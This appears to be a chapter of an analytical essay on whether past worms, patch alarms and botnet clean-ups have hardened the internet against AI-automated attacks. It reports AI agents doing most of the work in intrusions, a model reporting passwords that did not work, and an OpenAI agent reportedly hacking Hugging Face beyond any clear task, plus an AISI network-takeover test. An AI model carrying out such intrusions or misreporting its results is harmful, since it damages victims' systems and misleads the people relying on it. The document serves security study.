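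WannaCry is a better test, because by 2017 ransomware gangs were already attacking hospitals. In October 2016, a ransomware attack forced one NHS trust, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, to cancel 2,800 appointments. WannaCry infected the same trust seven months later. It also infected Barts Health, one of England's biggest trusts, which had been infected before too. Microsoft released the patch for the flaw WannaCry used in March 2017, after these earlier attacks, but the attacks had given both trusts a strong reason to install new patches quickly. Two trusts are too few to show how owners usually respond to an attack, and others may have learned more from theirs.

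Code Red provides better evidence that attacks can lead to repairs. From 24 July, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 of the originally infected machines every day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. For the rest of the month, the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. When it returned, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. The earlier repairs probably helped reduce the second outbreak, which reached about 275,000 addresses on its first day.

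Many owners acted because of the harm, far more than had acted on the warnings. But of the machines surveyed, all of which had already been infected once, more than a third still had the flaw.

### Witty and the careful users

The Witty worm attacked firewall products made by Internet Security Systems, so its victims had taken more trouble over security than most. The company announced the flaw and released the patch on 18 March 2004, and the worm began to spread the next evening. Within 45 minutes it had infected most of the machines it could reach, and it then gradually destroyed the data on their disks. Half of the infected machines had stopped transmitting after twelve hours, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to the damage the worm had done.

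These owners had about one day to install the patch. Earlier criminal attacks could hardly have prepared them unless the owners had learned from those attacks to patch everything within hours, which very few organisations manage even now.

Having few users didn't protect the product either. After Slammer, Moore and colleagues warned that a worm that fast could infect a group of 20,000 machines in under an hour, so less popular software was no longer safe. Witty confirmed this a year later, with about 12,000 victims. Whoever released it doesn't seem to have wanted money. A criminal seeking profit would have had little reason to write an exploit for so few machines, and even less to destroy them, since a broken machine can't send spam or be rented out.

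Shannon and Moore concluded that the "patch model for Internet security has failed spectacularly", because it relies on ordinary people to follow security news and install fixes at once. They published this in the summer of 2004, shortly before Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default in Windows XP. Automatic updates solve much of this problem for products that have them, but they help less when an attack comes within hours of the patch.

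### Reasons for reassurance

The worms infected a small share of all computers. The Morris worm may have reached 5% to 10% of the internet, but later worms reached a much smaller share. In January 2006, roughly 300 million computers were contacting Microsoft's update service. WannaCry is known to have affected 200,000 computers in 2017, which is less than 0.1% of that number. The highest estimate of its spread, 16 million computers, is about 5%. Its actual share would have been smaller on either figure, because there were many more computers by 2017.

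Famous outbreaks also make patching look worse than it is, because researchers mostly study the worms that succeed. Ramen and Lion, two worms from early 2001, spread to only a limited number of machines, and some worms probably failed without anybody noticing.

The worms infected a small share of all computers, but that doesn't mean most owners had patched. Each worm could use only one flaw or a few. Most computers escaped Slammer because they didn't run Microsoft's database software, and nobody knows what share of the computers running it had the patch. An attacker with exploits for twenty products could target twenty such groups, some of them overlapping. The outbreaks therefore show how many machines were open to one particular attack, and more must have been open to at least one of many attacks.

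People also recovered quickly. University programmers had a first partial fix for the Morris worm within twelve hours. Four days after WannaCry began, only two hospitals were still diverting emergency patients, and NHS England closed the incident after a week. Code Red was programmed to attack the White House website, but according to SpaceDaily, the attack failed because the webmaster had moved the site to a new address.

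The response in 1988 could have been faster if the fixes hadn't had to travel over the network under attack. At 3:34 a.m. on the first night, someone posted a warning with advice on stopping the worm, but overloaded machines delayed it for more than 24 hours. Many sites had disconnected themselves for safety, which also cut them off from the patches. GAO found that more than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the flaws.

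Luck made a large difference in 2017. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north of England, the Midlands and the east. NHS England thinks the worm reached these trusts earlier in the day, before Hutchins, a researcher outside the NHS, activated the kill switch that evening. It doesn't think their security was worse. Some trusts elsewhere may have had the same weakness and escaped because he acted in time. The lower number of infections in the south is therefore not good evidence that trusts there were better protected.

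WannaCry's kill switch was part of the worm's own program, as was Code Red's stopping date. Defenders made good use of the kill switch, but they can't rely on the next attacker to include one.

### Why such worms became rarer after 2017

Programs that spread themselves were still infecting computers after 2017. Emotet, which MalwareTech describes, had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021. It spread by sending convincing emails from its victims' accounts, so it needed recipients to fall for them. Worms that spread across the internet through a software flaw, without anyone clicking on anything, have become much less common.

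Better protection is one likely reason for the shortage of new worms. Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall and automatic updates after the worms of 2003, and home routers now shield many computers from direct contact with the internet. If these changes are the main cause, the shortage supports the claim that attacks harden the internet, although much of that hardening would be due to the earlier worms rather than to ordinary crime.

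Attackers could still find large numbers of exposed machines. The Hafnium group broke into tens of thousands in 2021, more than Witty infected, yet no outbreak on the scale of WannaCry followed. A shortage of exposed machines can't fully explain the absence of such an outbreak.

Criminals also have better ways to make money than releasing worms. WannaCry brought in no more than about a dollar for each computer it locked, while a gang that takes over one company's network can demand far more from that single victim. Hutchins says automated campaigns often get gangs into a network, and then people take over and try to reach as many of the company's systems as they can, because the ransom depends on how much they hold hostage. He thinks gangs haven't automated this second stage because they already succeed often enough without it.

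A worm also attracts attention, which prompts people to patch the flaw it uses. The return of Code Red led owners to patch machines they had neglected through weeks of warnings. An attacker who wants to keep using a flaw does better to avoid notice. Shannon and Moore anticipated this in 2004, when they called botnets a more sinister threat than worms. A botnet can use the same flaws while attracting much less attention, and its operator can give the machines new tasks at any time.

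Governments may have become more cautious for a different reason. Investigators attributed WannaCry to North Korea, and the US and its allies attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. Both worms did enormous damage to organisations that were probably not the intended targets. A government that wants to harm one opponent has good reason to prefer an attack it can confine to that opponent.

None of this explains why curious or spiteful people haven't released another Slammer. A student wrote the Morris worm and received probation, community service and a fine, and nobody seems to have made money from Slammer or Witty. People with similar motives presumably still exist, so releasing such a worm has probably become too difficult for most of them. This could be because fewer machines are exposed, or because exploits for modern software take more skill to write. Having fewer exposed machines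 would also hold back an AI-automated attack, but the skill needed to write exploits becomes less of an obstacle as AI systems improve.

More than nine years after Microsoft released the patch, some machines are still infected with WannaCry and attacking others. Between 15 May and mid-September 2017, NHS bodies identified another 92 organisations whose systems were trying to contact the address linked to its kill switch, though some may only have been running security checks. According to Hutchins, the kill switch stopped the ransomware but not the spreading, and anyone who puts a suitable decoy on the internet in 2026 will still see the worm trying to infect it.

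## Who repairs after an alarm, and who does not

Most patches come out with little publicity, so an owner who doesn't install one may never have heard of it. But a few flaws become such big news that almost everyone who looks after a server hears about them within a day or two. Machines that stay unpatched after an alarm like that must be unpatched for some other reason.

| Flaw | Made public | Repairs in the first days | Still exposed later | Attacks |
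|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | April 2014 | Roughly half to four fifths of vulnerable popular sites in two days | 3% of popular encrypted sites after two months | Began within a day |
| Log4Shell | December 2021 | 13% of affected Java packages in a week | 2.5% of machines after ten months | Began nine days before disclosure |
| React2Shell | December 2025 | Uncertain, because the scans changed | Still a target in autumn 2026 | Hundreds of machines compromised within two weeks |
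| PHP2Shell | October 2026 | Largest web hosts received the fix before its release | Millions of sites and servers after nine days | Millions of attempts, no publicly known victim by 26 October |

### Three earlier alarms

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Li and colleagues, 2014) estimates that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable when news of the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed broke. Two days later, 11% were still vulnerable. Repairs then slowed sharply, and about 3% remained vulnerable after two months.

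Installing the patch was only part of the repair. Attackers could have used Heartbleed to steal a site's private key, which proves the site's identity to visitors, so to be safe, owners also needed a new key and a new certificate. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates, and 14% of those that did kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

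The Log4Shell vulnerability affected Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. Many programs included Log4j only through another library, which slowed repairs. Google's security researchers found more than 35,000 affected packages in the main public collection of Java code, and about 13% had a fixed version within a week.

A machine repaired after an alarm may not stay repaired. In Tenable's later figures, the share of machines with the flaw fell from 10% in December 2021 to 2.5% in October 2022, but 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine. Of the vulnerable machines, 29% had previously been free of the flaw. This can happen when someone installs an old copy of a program on a repaired server.

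The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2022 that attackers had used the Log4Shell flaw less than many experts predicted. It also expected vulnerable copies of the affected software to survive for a decade or longer. CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with the flaw by late December 2021, but hackers backed by the Iranian government got into one agency through an unpatched server as early as February 2022.

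Some owners certainly patched React2Shell, a flaw in a popular toolkit for building websites, but the early figures don't show how many. Shadowserver counted about 77,700 vulnerable addresses on 5 December 2025 and 29,000 two days later, which looked like a very fast response. It then improved its scans and found about 165,000.

### How PHP2Shell became an emergency

About 70% of websites use PHP. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell. According to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026), they found the flaws through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models.

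People at the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, already knew about one of the flaws. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that an outside audit found it in 2024. Every possible fix risked breaking other software or slowing it down, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to break in, so work stalled and restarted for months. After Calif's report on 11 August 2026 showed what an attacker could do with the flaw, the fix became the security team's top priority.

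According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. If constant criminal hacking reliably exposed flaws, it should have exposed these, but as far as anyone knows, it didn't. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them in their own audits. When several friendly teams find the same flaws within months, a hostile team could plausibly find them too.

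The foundation tried to get the fix to the largest web hosts under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaws secret until a set date. Rumours began circulating on social media about two days before the release. A forum user who leaked the news hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then published a demonstration video by mistake, and copies spread after it was taken down. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. It also says Chainguard, a software distributor, published the fix hours early on 21 October, so attackers could study it while most owners were still waiting for it.

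*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws independently.

Owners who were paying attention could protect a website crudely but effectively by switching it off. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on 21 October, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). This works only if somebody is there to turn the site off, so a shop whose website was built by a freelancer six years ago probably stayed online throughout.

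### Millions of attempts and very few break-ins

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. It saw hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed.

Most of those attackers made little effort. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counts 1,187 attacking addresses in the first five days, half of which sent only one request. The known techniques needed several requests to the same server, and only 24 addresses sent ten or more to any one server. After 22 October, the number of new attacking addresses fell from 612 a day to about 130. But the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab recorded its busiest hour on 26 October, so some attackers were still interested.

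Decoy servers soon confirmed that the attack could work. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successes on decoys set up to be easy targets, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists two successes in 209,276 attempts by 28 October, or about one per 100,000. Both came from the same attacker.

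No victim of PHP2Shell was publicly known by the afternoon of 26 October. Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in. Any victims may have kept quiet or not noticed. By comparison, Microsoft found several hundred compromised machines within two weeks of React2Shell.

The difficulty of exploiting the bug probably contributed more to this good result than fast patching did. CrowdSec says that no public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. Trail of Bits says it has one that does, and has kept it private. If it had published the exploit on 22 October, owners might have had a far worse week even with the same patching. The embargo deserves some credit too, since it protected the biggest hosts and kept the details from most attackers until almost the end.

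Little is known about how many owners repaired their servers. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal (2026) that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, reported an end-of-life version, and only 85,000, under 2%, had the newest release available before the emergency. These counts are uncertain because many servers don't reveal their version, and some suppliers add security fixes to old versions without changing the version number. But they suggest that few owners routinely installed PHP updates as they came out.

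Many owners had no official patch to install, because PHP 8.1 and older versions get no fixed release, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Owners of those systems have to move their websites to a newer version of PHP, which can break the sites, and they may need to pay a programmer to fix them. On 30 October, Whittaker wrote that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

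Even the people who did patch had more to fix, because in late November researchers reported another flaw that reopened the same line of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). This flaw was harder to draw attention to because the catastrophe people had feared from the first one hadn't arrived, and people in the industry were already debating whether they had overreacted (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

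An alarm can be useful even if the feared attacks never come. Sanabria, who works in security, hoped the hype had got technical staff the support they needed to patch their most important systems. A manager who refuses to let anyone restart a server in an ordinary week may agree when the threat is on the evening news. The same manager may be harder to persuade next time.

### Infections that nobody removed

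The history of Conficker suggests that infected machines are no easier to get repaired than vulnerable ones, even though the harm has already happened. This worm began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released an emergency patch for the flaw it used. Security companies and internet authorities then took over the web addresses through which its makers could send orders. Infected computers kept contacting those addresses, which let defenders count the infections.

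*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these records to measure the clean-up in 62 countries. Six years after defenders took over the addresses, and long after the criminals had abandoned the botnet, nearly a million machines were still infected. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced Windows XP computers. Several countries had set up national centres to help the public remove infections, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect from them. Technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the difference between countries.

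Internet providers could have contacted the affected customers, but some may have decided that Conficker, a botnet without an operator, wasn't worth the trouble. That was a mistake if other criminals could use the same machines. Asghari and colleagues found that some computers infected with Conficker were also part of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords.

Mirai infected devices whose owners often didn't know the devices contained a computer worth attacking. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that Mirai captured nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Most were cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had factory passwords. On some models, the owner couldn't change the password.

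Mirai caused widespread alarm in October 2016, when its attacks made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach for much of a day. Its author had published the code a few weeks earlier, and other criminals have been adapting it ever since. In 2016, one of Mirai's largest attacks sent 623 gigabits of traffic a second to a journalist's website. In 2025, Cloudflare reported that a descendant called Aisuru had sent 29.7 terabits a second in one attack, almost fifty times as much. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the operators of another Mirai botnet were among those who tried PHP2Shell attacks.

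Botnet operators also move their machines from one flaw to the next. In CrowdSec's data, the biggest wave of PHP2Shell attempts came from 405 addresses in five hours, and 72% of those addresses had attacked React2Shell in the previous 90 days. CrowdSec interprets this as a single group of machines switching targets in a morning. It also means someone still thought React2Shell was worth trying more than seven months after the patch.

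### Criminals who look after hacked devices

A botnet operator makes money from a router only while it works. If the router breaks, the owner buys a new one, and if it becomes slow, the owner may restart it or call the provider. The operator therefore has good reason to keep the router running well and use it in moderation.

The operator also has to keep rivals out. If two gangs use the same camera to flood targets with traffic, each gets half its capacity, and the second gang may evict the first. Mirai removed some competing programs from the devices it infected and closed the remote-login services it had used to get in. Conficker blocked other attackers from using the flaw it had exploited.

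A device whose intruder locks out rivals is safer than before in one narrow sense, because most other criminals can't get in, but one criminal already has access. The protection also tends to be temporary. Restarting a device removed both Mirai and its barrier against rivals, but left the factory password in place. Conficker left its victims worse off in other ways by interfering with Windows updates and blocking the websites of security companies.

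A more deliberate example appeared in January 2020, when many companies had not yet fixed a serious flaw in Citrix network equipment. Researchers at the security company FireEye found that someone was breaking in, deleting other intruders' programs and blocking further attacks through the flaw. The intruder also left a hidden entrance that opened only with a secret key. The equipment would have resisted the usual attacks, and someone checking it quickly from outside might have thought it was repaired.

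This kind of repair complicates the hardening claim. It gives outside attackers fewer ways in, but it also makes many devices accessible through one operator's servers. Anyone who took over the servers of a botnet operator with 100,000 devices could gain all of them without finding a new flaw.

### Telling owners about the problem

Researchers have tested whether owners act when somebody contacts them directly. Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues found roughly 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable and notified the people responsible for a random half of them. After eight days, 39.5% of the notified group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the others. The notifications worked, but about 60% of the group that received them had still not patched, even though the flaw had been world news.

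In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) tested different kinds of message about several less famous problems. The most effective was a detailed message sent directly to the affected network's contact, which led an additional 11% of contacts to act. Most contacts did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only some of their machines, and reminders didn't help. In both experiments, a direct warning changed the behaviour of roughly one recipient in eight or nine.

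In these experiments, researchers could warn only people whose addresses they could find. Network contacts are often at an internet provider or hosting company, which has to pass on a warning about a customer's server before the customer can act. Warnings may therefore have a larger effect on owners who receive and understand them than the figures suggest.

An internet provider knows its customers and can restrict their connections as well as write to them. Çetin and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, ran an experiment with a Dutch provider and 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider restricted some customers' connections to a page that explained the problem and how to solve it, and 92% of these customers were free of the infection within 14 days. An email alone made no measurable difference compared with no message.

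This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared in the comparison group, whose customers were not notified. That was probably partly because people restart or unplug their devices for other reasons. Restricting the connection still removed most of the infections that would otherwise have stayed. Reinfection was also rare, at 5% in the following five months, a reassuring sign that ordinary people can deal with an infection when they have clear instructions and a strong reason to follow them.

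Providers don't do this more often because it costs them money and annoys customers, while the benefits mostly go to strangers. They act faster when their own service fails. In November 2016, an attack by a version of Mirai disrupted the routers of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. The company quickly released an update and asked customers to restart their routers, so they could install it without knowing what Mirai was.

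### Repairs by court order

Governments sometimes step in to clean up hacked machines. In 2021, a US operation against the Hafnium intrusions removed hidden programs from hundreds of mail servers, but it did not install Microsoft's patch or look for anything else the intruders had left. Servers whose owners had ignored the alarm therefore remained vulnerable.

The same limit applied to an operation against the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, which had hidden its activity behind a botnet of home and small-office routers. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer supported. With a court's permission, US officials deleted the malicious program from hundreds of routers around the end of 2023 and changed settings to keep it from coming back. The Justice Department warned that restarting a router would undo those changes. It had no better way to repair the routers short of replacing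 them.

Clean-ups can be very large when officials take over the servers that control a botnet. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners took over Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers that ransomware gangs used to get into companies. They redirected the computers to a server that sent them a program to remove the infection. In January 2025 the Justice Department said it had removed PlugX, a Chinese espionage program, from about 4,258 computers in the United States, again by using the program's own command system.

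These operations remove one intruder's access, and they can do so for people no warning would have reached. They require a court's permission, months of investigation and an intruder who has made central control possible. They also come after the damage. They do almost nothing to repair flaws that nobody has used yet, since a judge is unlikely to let the police rewrite the software on a private computer just because it might be attacked one day.

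### Which owners hear the alarm

An alarm works best when the owner has someone responsible for security, knows which machines are affected and can get a patch. Large web hosts met all these conditions before PHP2Shell was public. Their customers benefited without doing anything, just as people with a self-updating browser do. For a small business, the choice of hosting company may therefore matter more than whether its staff follow security news.

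Other owners hear the news but don't realise it applies to them. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside twelve-year-old routers, network storage boxes and many office appliances. Their owners never chose PHP and may not know what it is. Sanabria considers these devices a low risk as long as strangers can't reach them, so it was sensible to fix public websites first. But the devices still need fixing after the websites are done and the news has moved on.

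Repeated alarms would gradually solve the problem if different owners ignored each one. Suppose 10% of owners ignore any given alarm. If chance decides which 10%, only one owner in 10,000 will ignore four alarms in a row. If it is always the same 10%, a tenth of all owners will still be exposed after the fourth alarm, and their machines will have four well-known flaws instead of one. The real pattern is somewhere between these two cases, but the machines infected with both Conficker and GameOver Zeus, and the servers running versions of PHP that lost support years ago, suggest that many of the same owners fail to act every time.

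## What AI-automated attacks have done so far

At first, attackers used AI mainly to help with work that people directed, such as writing deceptive emails and summarising stolen data. In 2026, investigators documented many attacks in which an AI agent carried out most of the attack. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out and reacts to the result. These attacks give the first direct evidence on premise 5 of the hardening claim, that an AI attacker would need the same weaknesses criminals use.

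### The campaigns investigators have found

Anthropic published one of the first detailed cases in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, mostly with existing hacking tools, while people made a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

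A year later, some attackers had moved from simple chatbot requests to teams of AI agents, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google's analysts believe no person took part at any stage of one intrusion. The analysts found the system used in the intrusion, which they call exploit_agent, on a server that its operators had left exposed. It is designed to turn newly released patches for popular web software into attacks on sites that haven't installed them.

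The operators wrote their comments in Russian and seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Their server held data stolen from victims, but Google didn't disclose how many attacks had succeeded, as Matthews (2026) points out in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. The server also held ordinary programs for tasks such as guessing passwords, so the operators may have used those to steal some of the data. The system is labeled a "pilot" in a note in its settings, according to Markovic (2026) in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

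People played a larger part in the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman (2026) describe in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. Both work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, counts more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026, against targets including governments, hotels, manufacturers and schools. In each campaign, a person chose the goal, broke into a vulnerable web application and handed over to an AI agent. The agents then collected passwords and moved on to other machines, using familiar tools and publicly known flaws. One agent hid ways back into a Windows server in more than 40 places within half an hour.

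Unit 42 has also published *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (2026), in which Cruz, Bareil and colleagues describe an attacker whose agents breached a company's network within hours. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers break-ins at organisations that one would expect to take security seriously, at least in semiconductors and defence.

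The tool with the most clearly documented harm is ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026 for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists attacks since August on financial, government, energy, healthcare and other organisations around the world. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers using ARTEX took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

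*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions, causing national scandals in both countries. Microsoft linked Chinese state-backed hackers to another ARTEX attack, on the IT management company ConnectWise. That attack led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 connected customer accounts, according to JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attempted sign-ins can fail, so the number is better evidence of the attackers' reach than of the damage they did.

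Otto reports that in the summer of 2026 one of OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, though it didn't seem to be aiming at specific targets. An agent like this doesn't need to make money from its victims, so it could attack systems that criminals ignore for economic reasons.

These cases are probably not typical of all AI-automated attacks, because investigators found some of them through the attackers' own blunders, and more careful attackers are harder to catch. Google's analysts could study exploit_agent because its operators had exposed their server. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes another case, in which an attacker tried to exploit more than 400 targets. Unit 42 could read the instructions because the agent had accidentally made its own files public.

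People can also suspect AI without evidence. The FBI published its alert on 13 November 2026, during a run of outages that affected Microsoft 365, US air travel and several large banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence has linked the outages to ARTEX.

### Mostly known flaws

Matthews reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says most attackers still rely on "known, unfixed issues" and simply exploit them faster and in more places.

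This partly supports premise 5, because so far AI attackers have mostly used the same kinds of weakness as criminals. But it counts against premise 4, that repairs cover most systems. Agents that depend on known flaws got into banks, factories and government offices. If decades of crime had forced owners to fix those flaws, the agents would have found little to attack.

According to the FBI, ARTEX is especially good at exploiting systems that get less attention than an organisation's main ones, such as supplier portals, employee applications and old services that still run. A bank may defend its payment system very well but hardly look at a website that three departments use to order equipment. This matters for the hardening claim because a human attacker has to decide whether that website is worth an afternoon, while an agent can try it along with everything else.

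Attackers have also started using AI to develop exploits for unknown flaws. In May 2026, Google's researchers reported the first criminal group they had seen using a zero-day exploit that they believe AI helped to develop, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026). Otto reports that Google then counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. That is only one month's count, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI. Still, it is a reason not to assume that AI attackers will keep to known flaws.

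Many AI-written exploits don't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP2Shell flaws appeared within days of the patches, and most of them failed. Defenders waste time checking whether each one is real, but attackers can do much less than the number of published exploits suggests.

### How AI does in controlled tests

Controlled tests can measure how often agents fail, which investigators can't do because they see only the attacks that somebody noticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately made the network vulnerable and given it no security software or active defenders. According to MalwareTech, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

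Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). The rate also depends on how much computing an attacker pays for. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt, and the model's results were still improving at that limit.

A simple model shows why small improvements in reliability could matter a lot. Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of getting through each of the 32 steps, and the attempt ends at its first failure. Its chance of taking over the network is then

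p³².

For this to equal 30%, *p* has to be about 96.3%. An agent with this *p* would complete about 18 steps on average, not far from the 22 that AISI measured.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 94% | 14% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent whose success rate at each step rises from 96.3% to 99% more than doubles its chance of taking over the network. If a company instead adds three defences, each with an even chance of stopping the agent, the original 30% chance falls to less than 4%. These figures are only illustrations, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can often try again after a failure.

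AISI's result therefore probably overstates what this model could have done against a similar network with working defences. However, the model dates from April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

### Hutchins's case against the alarm

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm, published the most detailed argument against the alarm over AI-automated attacks on MalwareTech in September 2026. He writes that defenders have faced automated attacks since the Morris worm. He also argues that AI is one of the slowest ways to automate anything, and that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

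He also thinks criminals have little reason to adopt AI. They want whatever is cheap, reliable and easy to maintain, and they can already buy malicious software, stolen access and skilled labour as services. Attackers get from one infected computer to a whole company network in such similar ways each time that an ordinary script could probably do it, though gangs succeed often enough without one.

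Hutchins says publicity makes AI attacks seem common. A single attack that involves AI makes headlines, while ordinary fraud against huge numbers of people does not. PromptLock, which news sites called the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project never used in a real attack. He adds that security companies profit from the idea that only AI can stop AI attacks.

His warning about marketing applies to several sources here, including Google and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products. The FBI doesn't sell any, but its alert draws partly on private companies' research.

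Hutchins wrote that AI-automated attacks used familiar methods and were extremely rare. Later reports support the first claim more than the second. Hultquist agrees that the methods are familiar, and the agents that Unit 42 tracked mostly used standard tools. But within about ten weeks of Hutchins's statement, Google, Unit 42 and the FBI had together described campaigns against dozens of industries and countries. Some of those campaigns were already under way when he wrote.

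His own account of criminals helps explain how this could happen. If criminals prefer ready-made tools to building their own, they should adopt AI as soon as it comes in a convenient form, as it did with ARTEX. The FBI traces malicious use of ARTEX to August 2026, weeks after its release. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. The original developer withdrew the tool in October, but copies and a paid version remain available.

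It also now seems less likely that a script would do just as well. In one campaign, according to Faisal, an agent tried five methods of gaining more control after earlier attempts failed. Other agents moved between Linux, Windows and cloud systems. A script can do this only if its author has prepared for each situation, while an agent can often work out what to do without that preparation.

Hutchins is still probably right that most attacks don't need AI. None of these reports gives the share of attacks that agents carry out. Unit 42's latest annual report covers more than 750 incidents, or about 190 a quarter, while Dekel and Fakterman reported a little over ten campaigns in three months. The counts cover different things, but they suggest that agents ran only a small part of what Unit 42 saw.

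People disagree partly because they mean different things by "using AI". Hultquist has said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). That would include a gang that only uses a chatbot to translate its ransom notes, which isn't an AI-automated attack.

Forecasts differ even more. In an interview published by Unit 42, Andy Piazza, one of its directors, said AI-assisted attacks had not yet reached a level that called for a new defence strategy. By August 2026, the same team was warning that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers (Kapko, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, 2026). *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an October conference where many people expected the internet to become severely hostile within six to twelve months, which would go far beyond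 any of the campaigns above.

### Does AI explain why attacks are faster?

Attacks have become much faster in recent years, and security companies often cite AI as one reason. The main measurements cover different stages of an attack.

| What investigators measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from break-in to data theft (Unit 42) | 9 days in 2021 | 2 days in 2024 |
| Time to data theft in Unit 42's 2026 report | 5 hours | About 72 minutes |
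| Average time from the first machine to another machine or greater privileges (CrowdStrike) | Longer in 2021 | 29 minutes in 2025 |
| Median gap between commands in Unit 42's AI campaigns | 23.9 seconds with a person in charge | 1.4 seconds with an agent in charge |

A Unit 42 text published by CXO Insight ME presents the fall from nine days to two as following the arrival of AI, but that series starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, the first widely used chatbot of its kind, came out at the end of November 2022. Hutchins makes the same objection to the figures from CrowdStrike, another security company. Those figures had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT, and CrowdStrike offers little evidence that AI kept them falling afterwards.

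Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious, describing AI only as a possible contributor to the fall from five hours to 72 minutes. Better criminal services or more practice could have caused the same fall.

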